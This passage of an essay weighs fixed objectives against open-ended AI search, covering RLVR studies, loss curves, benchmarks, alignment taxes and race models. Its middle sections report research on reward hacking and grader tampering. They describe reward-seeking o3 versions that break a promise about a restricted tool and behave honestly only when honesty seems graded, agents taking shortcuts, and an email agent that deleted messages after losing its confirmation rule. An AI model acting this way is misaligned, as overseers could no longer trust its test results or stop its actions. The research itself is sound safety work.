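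Pass@256 also doesn't measure a capability ceiling in the strict sense. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of tries, even random text would eventually contain the right answer. If the base model's coverage did set a limit, the trained models were still far below it. Across six training algorithms, their first-try scores on the test problems were more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

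### Whether longer training adds anything new

The main reply is that these experiments stopped too early or used the wrong problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which extended what models could solve on puzzles with letter shapes on a grid, where the base model did poorly. The paper also reports a controlled test that trained a model in stages on families of artificial problems requiring strategies outside its earlier training. The model eventually solved one family completely.

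Artificial puzzles are a fair test of whether RLVR *can* produce something new, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines ordinary training, using 29 grade-school math problems that a small model had failed before RLVR and solved afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29. The paper concludes that short training mainly brings out existing ability, while sustained training can add modest improvements in reasoning if the model still has room to improve.

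Researchers can also disagree about what a rise in coverage means. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 stages of training. Its first-try score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that the model learned no new way of thinking, partly because the base model could already solve nearly everything. They also found that simple detectors, trained to spot planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, worked about equally well at every stage. This is reasonable evidence that training didn't sharpen the model's internal representation of mistakes. But the rise in coverage counts against treating the base model's pass@256 as a limit.

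*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of only totals. It reports that during standard RLVR, the model learns to solve some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 tries, but stops solving others, and these losses increasingly cancel the gains. The total can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. The researchers also grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and trained on each group separately. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, presumably because later attempts occasionally succeeded. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256.

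*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. If a correct approach works 2% of the time, eight attempts will all miss it about 85% of the time, and training may settle on a wrong approach before the model ever produces the right one. The paper's proposed fix preserves the base model's coverage but does not find kinds of solution that the base model lacks.

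Developers could also reward a model for correct solutions that differ from one another, much as quality-diversity search does. Making the output more random is apparently not enough. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's randomness to match its base model's, coverage improved but stayed below the base model's. A reward for diversity would change what the model is scored on, but the new objective could be just as fixed as the old one.

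The experiments indicate that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as many researchers practiced it in 2025, tended to reduce the variety of models' outputs. Training on harder problems, in stages or for longer can offset this while keeping the reward fixed. The experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the largest ones.

### The loss curve and the plateau forecast

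The best public evidence on the largest models comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He argues that most modern AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text.

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The differences look small. GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%.

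Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the independent evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

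The exact slope may be unreliable, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though the blogger doubts this. Anthropic's loss has also been falling, according to a curve that its chief science officer published in December (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

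The acceleration may also be partly due to OpenAI catching up after a delay. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve includes progress that would otherwise have come earlier, and OpenAI may not be able to sustain that pace.

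These figures are relevant to a 2024 forecast by Hughes and colleagues that scaling on passively collected data would soon stop bringing improvements. For a while the forecast seemed right. According to the blog post, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5.

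Capabilities kept rising throughout this period. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

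In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again, so the forecast of a lasting plateau has failed. A narrower version could still be true, because Hughes and colleagues were writing about scale alone and passively collected data, and the loss figures do not separate the effects of larger models, better algorithms and better data. Data may matter most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and newer methods improved it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were tiny by current standards, but the result shows how much developers can gain by selecting and filtering text rather than just collecting more.

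Which of these factors caused the improvement hardly matters for premise 3, because they all lowered the same loss and the objective of predicting the next token never changed. The loss has a limit, as a chess engine's win rate does, because some of what people write is unpredictable. But so far, small reductions in loss have come with large gains in ability.

### A proof with a fixed target

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its mathematics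 library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is an almost perfect example of a specified goal. Its statement had been fixed for more than 160 years, and a program could check whether a proposed proof was complete. Lehman and Stanley would expect deception to be severe for such an ambitious target, because a partial proof gives little indication of how much remains. Alpöge and Claude still reached it, which is strong evidence against a low ceiling on mathematical problems with a checkable answer.

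The achievement still depended partly on open-ended search. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Like other language models, Claude had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics that people mostly wrote for reasons unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis. One could think of that mathematics as stepping stones that generations of mathematicians left by following their interests.

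A defender of the ceiling might therefore say that fixed objectives work well as long as someone else supplies the questions and the concepts. This claim is weaker than premise 3 and harder to dismiss. If it is true, curious people working with goal-directed systems would be very capable, and a developer could make a lot of progress without building an AI system that chooses its own direction.

### Where the strongest models fall short

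If fixed objectives limited models mainly on open questions, models should do worse on research than on problems with known answers. Epoch AI tests this with tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them as a school might train its students for a standardized test. Epoch instead judges the models' work by the standards it would expect a human employee to meet.

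*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

A loss of variety would explain these weaknesses, but it doesn't easily explain the difference in scores between models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, yet Astra averaged 65% against Epoch's standard, 17 points less than Fable. If both models owe their abilities mainly to text prediction and reinforcement learning, a gap that large suggests the details of training matter a great deal. The two leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had averaged 65%, so the best score also seems to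 be rising quickly.

RSI Bench, from the company Scale AI, tests whether AI agents can do the research that improves AI. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes its 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to designing better evaluators. Each agent starts with a working solution and gets up to 12 hours on one high-end chip or the equivalent. It can run experiments and check its results any number of times, and then receives a score on a hidden test.

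The score is the share of the gap between the starting solution and a perfect result that the agent closes. For example, if the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points, or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap across all tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

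These numbers are not percentages of human ability, and a perfect result may be impossible. Without scores from human researchers working under the same limits, 29.7% could be either poor or excellent. The low score on pretraining is more informative because it shows that progress is uneven. The failures that Yi and Gosai describe are also more informative, since they show that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and tried shortcuts.

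A lack of open-endedness could explain some of this. An agent that considers only familiar ideas will often test the wrong ones, and RLVR can reduce the variety of a model's attempts. But every task on RSI Bench has a fixed, measurable target, and pursuing such a target too hard doesn't easily explain stopping early, because an agent intent on maximizing its score would have used the remaining time.

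Weak evaluation is a better explanation for the failures at Epoch. A program can check a proof, but it can't easily check whether a researcher has noticed the most important finding in a set of results. Reinforcement learning therefore provides a weaker signal for that skill, or rewards something that only resembles it. This would explain how a model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still write a disappointing research report. Shortcuts fit this explanation too, since an imperfect checker sometimes rewards them.

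That explanation fits the pretraining tasks less well, because their results can be measured. Those tasks may be difficult because getting good evidence takes a lot of computation. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and an agent with a few hours of computation can test only a few ideas. Lack of practice could also be a cause. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one coding test that gives models only five tries and no external tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

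All four causes probably contribute, and they call for different remedies. Developers could provide better evaluation, more practice and larger budgets for experiments while keeping the objective fixed, or at least under their control. Only a lack of open-endedness would give them a reason to let the system choose what to pursue, and the evidence for that cause is the least direct.

### A comparison that nobody has made

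The evidence against a low ceiling is also seriously incomplete, because nobody has compared a frontier model trained on fixed objectives with one trained by open-ended search using equal computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparisons were much smaller, used unequal resources and relied on the same benchmark in every version. The strongest models show that fixed objectives have made AI much more capable, but not that another method would have done worse.

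People also shape nearly every result by choosing most of the questions, designing the rewards, deciding when a benchmark has become too easy and writing the next one. Some of the progress that seems to vindicate fixed objectives may therefore have come from people changing those objectives.

A fair comparison would start three systems from the same base model and give them the same total computation, including computation used on failed attempts and on judging results. They would also get the same amount of human help, and the researchers would record every hour of it. The first system would train on a fixed set of tasks. The second would choose or invent its own tasks and keep an archive of what it had tried. The third would train on the fixed tasks, but with an archive and a reward for diversity. Without this third system, a win for open-ended search might only reflect a better way of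 pursuing the same objective.

The final tests would have to be unfamiliar to every system. Outside experts could write them before training begins and include some problems that no program can grade. Judges would score those answers without knowing which system produced them. The researchers should report both first-try success and success over many tries, since RLVR can raise one and lower the other.

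They would also have to repeat the comparison with different amounts of computation. Suppose the system with fixed tasks scored 40, 50, 55 and 57 as computation rose tenfold each time, while the open-ended one scored 20, 35, 50 and 65. The system with fixed tasks would score higher in the first three comparisons and lower in the fourth. A ceiling would show up in the shape of the whole curve, so a study that used only one amount of computation could easily miss it. At frontier scale, each point on that curve would require training another very expensive model.

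## Whether giving up open-endedness would be an alignment tax

If someone ran that comparison and open-ended search performed better, developers who kept to specified goals would be giving up performance. Many people would call that loss an *alignment tax*, which is the extra cost or lost performance that comes from making an AI system aligned. ("Aligned" here means roughly that the system does what its developers and users intend.) But the term fits only if specified goals make a system more aligned. Otherwise, developers would lose performance without gaining any alignment.

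### How researchers measure the tax

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped popularize the term. Jan Leike, while leading the safety team at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds of alignment tax. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the system. A *development tax* is the money, computing power and staff time that alignment takes. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time needed to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release.

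Leike suggested expressing the performance tax as the extra computation an aligned system needs during use to match the unaligned one. If the aligned system needs two attempts at every task to do as well as the unaligned system does in one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks and one at the rest, it averages 1.3 attempts, so the tax is 30%. A developer can easily convert such figures into money. By this measure, premise 3 implies that the tax on any ability above the capability ceiling would be infinite, because no amount of computation gets a system past a true ceiling.

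The taxes that developers measured in the early 2020s were far smaller. OpenAI produced InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which made the model worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing in some text like GPT-3's original training data reversed most of the decline. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time and about three once OpenAI could reuse its code and data. In some cases, alignment training improved a model's test scores, making the performance tax negative.

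These models are long out of date, and Leike expected the methods behind them to fail once models could do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. But the measurements still have the advantage of comparing the same model before and after alignment training, which makes the training the likely cause of any difference.

An open-ended system may differ from a specified-goal system in how it searches, what it produces and how much it costs to run, so it is not just the same system before alignment training. A gap in ability between the two is an alignment tax only if holding a system to a stated goal makes it more aligned and the open-ended system's extra ability is useful to somebody.

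### Whether a stated goal makes a system aligned

Designers can state the wrong goal. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games for language models, each with a built-in flaw, such as a proxy for the real aim, a chance to tamper with the reward, or a model that grades its own work. Reinforcement learning often taught the models to exploit these flaws, even though nobody told them to.

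A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The problem didn't show in its training score, because running right always led to the coin.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the wrong goal is a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's output. A *reward-seeking* model adjusts its behavior to whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like an aligned one, so a test has to use situations where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

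Stating the conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize the test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because that was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's information through training:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which graders reward one coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The documents did not describe how AI models respond, so the model could not simply imitate them.
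2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

If a model uses a style 80% of the time when graders like it and users don't, and 30% of the time when users like it and graders don't, the gap is 50 percentage points in the graders' favor. A model that followed users' preferences would show a gap in the users' favor.

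The documents have to describe two opposing preferences. When they described only one in preliminary experiments, models inferred that everyone else shared it. For example, the researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about a European law that required a certain style, it concluded that the leadership supported the law, so it adopted the style.

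*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of its method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, and Redwood had also judged that it learned to cheat less thoroughly.

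They then applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When neither party to the conflict was the grader, the gap changed much less.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

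| Version of o3 | Documents on a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents on a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before seeing the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep most of its promises. The model might therefore have passed an ordinary honesty test if it expected the test to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues worry about this because high scores on alignment tests would no longer distinguish aligned models from those that behave well only when graded.

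This is good evidence that training on a stated objective can make a model less faithful to its developers' intentions. However, it comes from unreleased versions of one model without safety training, and the researchers claim their results only for the kinds of task they tested. The effect may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find it. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed too much from o3's for a fair comparison. Still, it suggests that such training does not inevitably produce reward-seeking.

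### Why varied training may not help

Putting the coin in different places addresses the coin problem, because running right stops working. A reward-seeking model, however, still does well wherever it can predict the grader, and more variety may even encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores this hypothesis with a toy mathematical model.

Training on varied tasks could favor reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants, over narrow habits. Suppose a model starts out 100 times more likely to solve a task through a narrow habit than through reward-seeking, and each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that works. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, both strategies have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 100 times stronger. If the 20 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task that each need a different habit, each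 habit doubles only twice, while reward-seeking works on every task and doubles 20 times. Reward-seeking then ends up more than 2,600 times stronger than any single habit.

In the forum post's model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training must be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause.

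If more varied training does encourage reward-seeking, that weakens the case for specified goals, but it is at least as much of a problem for open-ended systems. Many of them, such as AdA, also train agents with rewards and generate many different tasks. A system that keeps inventing tasks could therefore be especially prone to reward-seeking. Even without a target outcome, a system like OMNI, which uses a language model to judge what is interesting, might similarly produce agents that learn to seek high ratings from that model.

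A stated goal gives people something to compare a system's behavior with. Højmark and colleagues could show that o3 had drifted toward satisfying the grader because they had specified what its developers were supposed to want. Showing that a system has gone wrong is much harder if nobody has said what it is for. Specified goals may therefore make misalignment easier to detect without preventing it.

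### Control and creativity

Sheth and colleagues hold that open-ended AI trades control for creativity. Such a system can reach solutions that nobody could have specified, which also makes it hard to steer toward results that are reliably valuable or safe. Guidance also goes out of date as the system acquires new skills and its environment changes. For instance, a rule against running unfamiliar programs may stop working well once the agent learns to write its own programs.

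They define the risk of a future artifact A as R(A) = E[h(A) | M], where h(A) is the harm it would do and M is what the observer has learned so far. This is the average harm the observer should expect given that knowledge. An artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is no higher than some limit ε. A safety certificate fails if one artifact is within the limit but a later one exceeds it.

Suppose the risk limit is 2, and misuse of a system's designs would cause 100 units of harm. A design with a 1% chance of misuse has a risk of 1 and passes. If a later design has a 5% chance, its risk is 5, so the earlier result is little evidence that the system as a whole is safe.

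The formula shows why one test before release is not enough, but it leaves out the harder case, in which an artifact seems safe in advance and turns out not to be. It estimates the risk of both artifacts from the same knowledge M, so the observer can already see that the later one is too dangerous. The formula also doesn't mention objectives. A system with a fixed objective could fail in the same way if it kept producing more powerful designs, and the program that adds a grammar rule every day is open-ended but harmless.

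One of Sheth and colleagues' own examples of failure involves a system that had a task. A user had told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on a real email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that shortened its context discarded this instruction. The agent carried on with its task and started deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The agent still had its goal but had lost the limit on it, so a clearer goal would not have helped. Storing its safety instructions permanently might have.

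Their argument is stronger on development costs. If a model stays the same after release, its developer can do much of the alignment work once and spread the cost over many users. A system that keeps changing needs repeated checks and new guidance, perhaps from overseers that adapt with it. Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how much more complex each new artifact may be, so people can keep up. All of this takes staff and time, and the complexity limits would also slow discovery. An open-ended system could therefore have a higher alignment tax than a specified-goal system, even if it were more capable before alignment.

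Some skeptics think such measures would either fail or destroy what makes open-ended search worthwhile. Sheth and colleagues reply that finding risks early can preserve the benefits and prevent overregulation later. Open-ended methods can also help with safety, for instance by generating a wide range of attacks to test a model against. A developer who gave up open-ended methods entirely might lose some alignment as well as some performance.

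### When guidance pays for itself

Hughes and colleagues worry about obscure theorems and useless molecules, which are a problem for usefulness as well as safety, so guidance could help with both. They add that the system would need to point people to unexpected and possibly important results, since nobody could find them in a large enough stream of artifacts.

Guidance might therefore have a negative tax. The figures in this example are invented:

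| | Unguided search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts per day | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share that is useful | 1% | 5% |
| Useful artifacts per day | 10 | 20 |
| Artifacts to check for each useful one | 100 | 20 |

Guidance cuts total output by 60%, which would be a heavy tax for a developer who counted every artifact. But it doubles the useful output, so a developer who counted only useful artifacts would see a gain. The guided and unguided searches produce the same number of useful artifacts when 2.5% of the guided ones are useful. Below that share, guidance reduces useful output too.

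If checking is the bottleneck, guidance looks even better. A team that can check only 100 artifacts a day would find one useful result without guidance and five with it. Guidance would then be worthwhile whenever more than 1% of the guided artifacts were useful. This applies less to mathematics, where a program can check proofs with little effort, although somebody still has to decide which theorems matter.

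The example treats all useful artifacts as equally valuable, which favors guidance. Suppose that one in a hundred of the useful unguided finds is a breakthrough that guidance would have ruled out. Unguided search then produces 9.9 ordinary finds and 0.1 breakthroughs a day. Unguided search matches the 20 finds from guided search if a breakthrough is worth 101 ordinary finds, and does better if a breakthrough is worth more. A new class of antibiotics, for example, could easily be worth more than a hundred small improvements to existing drugs.

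The evidence about stepping stones matters most here, because guidance favors whatever looks promising now, and stepping stones often don't. This disadvantage may also take time to appear. If guided search used up the good ideas within its reach, and its useful share halved every year, it would lose its lead after one year. A short trial would therefore make guidance look better than it is in the long run.

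OMNI provides some experimental support for a negative tax, since its agent learned more tasks when a language model steered it toward interesting ones. But OMNI deliberately included many boring and impossible tasks, and guidance should help most in that setting. Guidance might help much less, or even do harm, in a field where nobody can tell in advance what will matter.

#### Useful is not the same as aligned

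Guiding a system toward useful results doesn't necessarily make it safe. Guiding a search toward profitable chemicals might lead it to find more poisons too. To make the guided search in the example acceptably safe, the developer might add a review that rejects a quarter of its useful finds as too dangerous to develop. That would leave 15 a day, still more than the 10 from unguided search.

The guided and reviewed system has a negative alignment tax compared with unguided search. But a developer who could have guidance without the review would get 20 finds a day, and compared with that option, the review reduces useful output by 25%. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt any guidance that makes a system more useful, whether or not they care about safety, so their rivals can gain an advantage only by skipping the parts of alignment that make it less useful.

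## How models of a race predict developers would respond

If open-ended systems are more capable than specified-goal ones but also riskier, racing developers won't necessarily switch to them. Their choice also depends on how much a better system improves a developer's chance of winning, and on how much of the added harm the developer would suffer itself.

*Competitive pressure* is how much each extra unit of investment in winning raises a developer's chance of winning, if its rivals' investment stays the same. If luck alone decides the winner, there is no pressure, however large the prize. There is also little pressure on a developer that is so far ahead or behind that investing more would hardly change the result. Pressure tends to be highest when rivals are nearly level.

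### Two developers and one decision

Suppose two equally matched developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, so each can expect 50. Either can switch to an open-ended system that is 10% more capable. If only one switches, its expected prize rises to 70 and its rival's falls to 30. If both switch, each can expect 50 again. Each open-ended system also exposes A and B to an expected loss of 15 each, perhaps through accidents that turn the public against the whole industry.

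| | B keeps its specified-goal system | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its specified-goal system | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 15, B gets 55 |
| A switches | A gets 55, B gets 15 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Whatever B does, A gains 5 by switching, because it wins 20 more of the prize and suffers 15 of harm from its own system. The same is true for B. Both therefore switch, and each ends up with 20 instead of the 50 it would have if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

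Each percentage point of capability advantage shifts 2 units of the prize, and switching costs 15, so switching is worthwhile only if the open-ended system is more than 7.5% more capable. At 5%, switching shifts only 10 units, so neither developer switches.

The threshold would change with competitive pressure. If customers were slow to leave their suppliers, so that each point moved only 1, an open-ended system would need an advantage of more than 15%. The threshold would also be 15% if each developer had to pay for the harm its system did to its rival, since the full cost of switching would then be 30. Premise 4 is that the gap in capability is large enough to decide competition, and whether it is depends on the pressure and the harm in a particular race.

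### Skimping on precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers choose how many precautions to take. Each of n teams has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

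The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

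The table applies the formulas to maximum enmity (e = 1). The largest possible advantage in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution when μ is 1, and twice as much when μ is 2.

| Whose skill each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

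The risk of disaster falls when skill matters more, because teams then gain less by skimping on safety. The race is generally more dangerous when teams know more about skill levels. When every team knows everyone's skill, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes large risks.

More teams usually raise the risk too, except when teams know only their own skill. In that case, teams with low skill take the risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them will win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

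Applying this model to open-ended systems would mean counting a specified goal as a precaution. But scoring teams by c − s builds in the assumption that a team always gets ahead by dropping a precaution, and for specified goals, that assumption has to be proved to establish premise 4.

### Adding rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on safety lowers the risk that AGI will cause a catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

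When the number of firms exceeds a critical number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, as reported by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Extra resources always speed up development, but below the critical number they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make development less safe in an industry with few firms.

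*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race with illustrative numbers. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable, while the share for safety stays at 5%. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. With Gan's numbers, a one-year head start over a rival multiplies those odds by about 2.5.

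| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the competitive pressure so that three labs will spend 50% on capability, so these results are not forecasts. We can use the model to estimate how much pressure would explain such a race, but not whether real labs are under that much. Under a common rule, labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least 0.25 percentage points, while three racing labs would require at least 8.3 points. Of that difference, 0.5 points come from ignoring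 harm to rivals and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

The two models differ somewhat on what happens if one firm holds back. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one of three labs holds back slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has at stake apart from the prize. If it is worth less, they speed up. Even when a lab holds back a great deal, its rivals slow down only partly, so the effect is much smaller than that of a rule that applies to every lab.

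### Safety research that speeds up the race

Research that makes open-ended systems safer may not make the race less dangerous. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from an AI governance research organization, illustrates why. As Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains, a developer in this model chooses a point on a curve where higher performance means lower safety. A breakthrough in safety research raises the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. Developers may then accept more risk to get more performance, as a cyclist might ride faster with a helmet. This is called *risk compensation*, and in a race it can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

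Developers already near the limit of what is technically possible can't gain much performance by taking more risks, so for them a breakthrough does improve safety. Improving only the leader's safety can also reduce overall risk.

In the two-developer example, a safety improvement can leave both developers worse off, which is an extreme version of risk compensation. Suppose the open-ended system has a 5% advantage, so neither developer switches. Then researchers reduce the harm from each system from 15 to 8. A developer that switches now gains 10 and loses 8, so both switch, and each ends up with 34 instead of 50. This happens partly because the example allows only two options. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely that a safety improvement would increase the total risk in practice.

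It is more plausible that labs would lose only part of a safety gain by speeding up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

### When shared danger holds developers back

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear would not keep developers from using open-ended systems, even if those systems were dangerous to everyone. In its model of a race for AGI, the winner takes everything, and developers race as if the danger did not exist, however large the catastrophe would be.

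Whether this follows depends on whether a second switch adds more harm. In the two-developer example, a second open-ended system does another 15 of harm. Suppose instead that the harm happens only once, when the first developer switches. With a 5% advantage, a developer whose rival has already switched gets 25 by holding back and 35 by switching too. A larger catastrophe lowers both numbers equally, so it gives that developer no reason to hold back. However, a developer whose rival has not switched gets 50 by holding back and 45 by switching. The example then has two stable outcomes, one in which both developers switch and a better one in which neither does.

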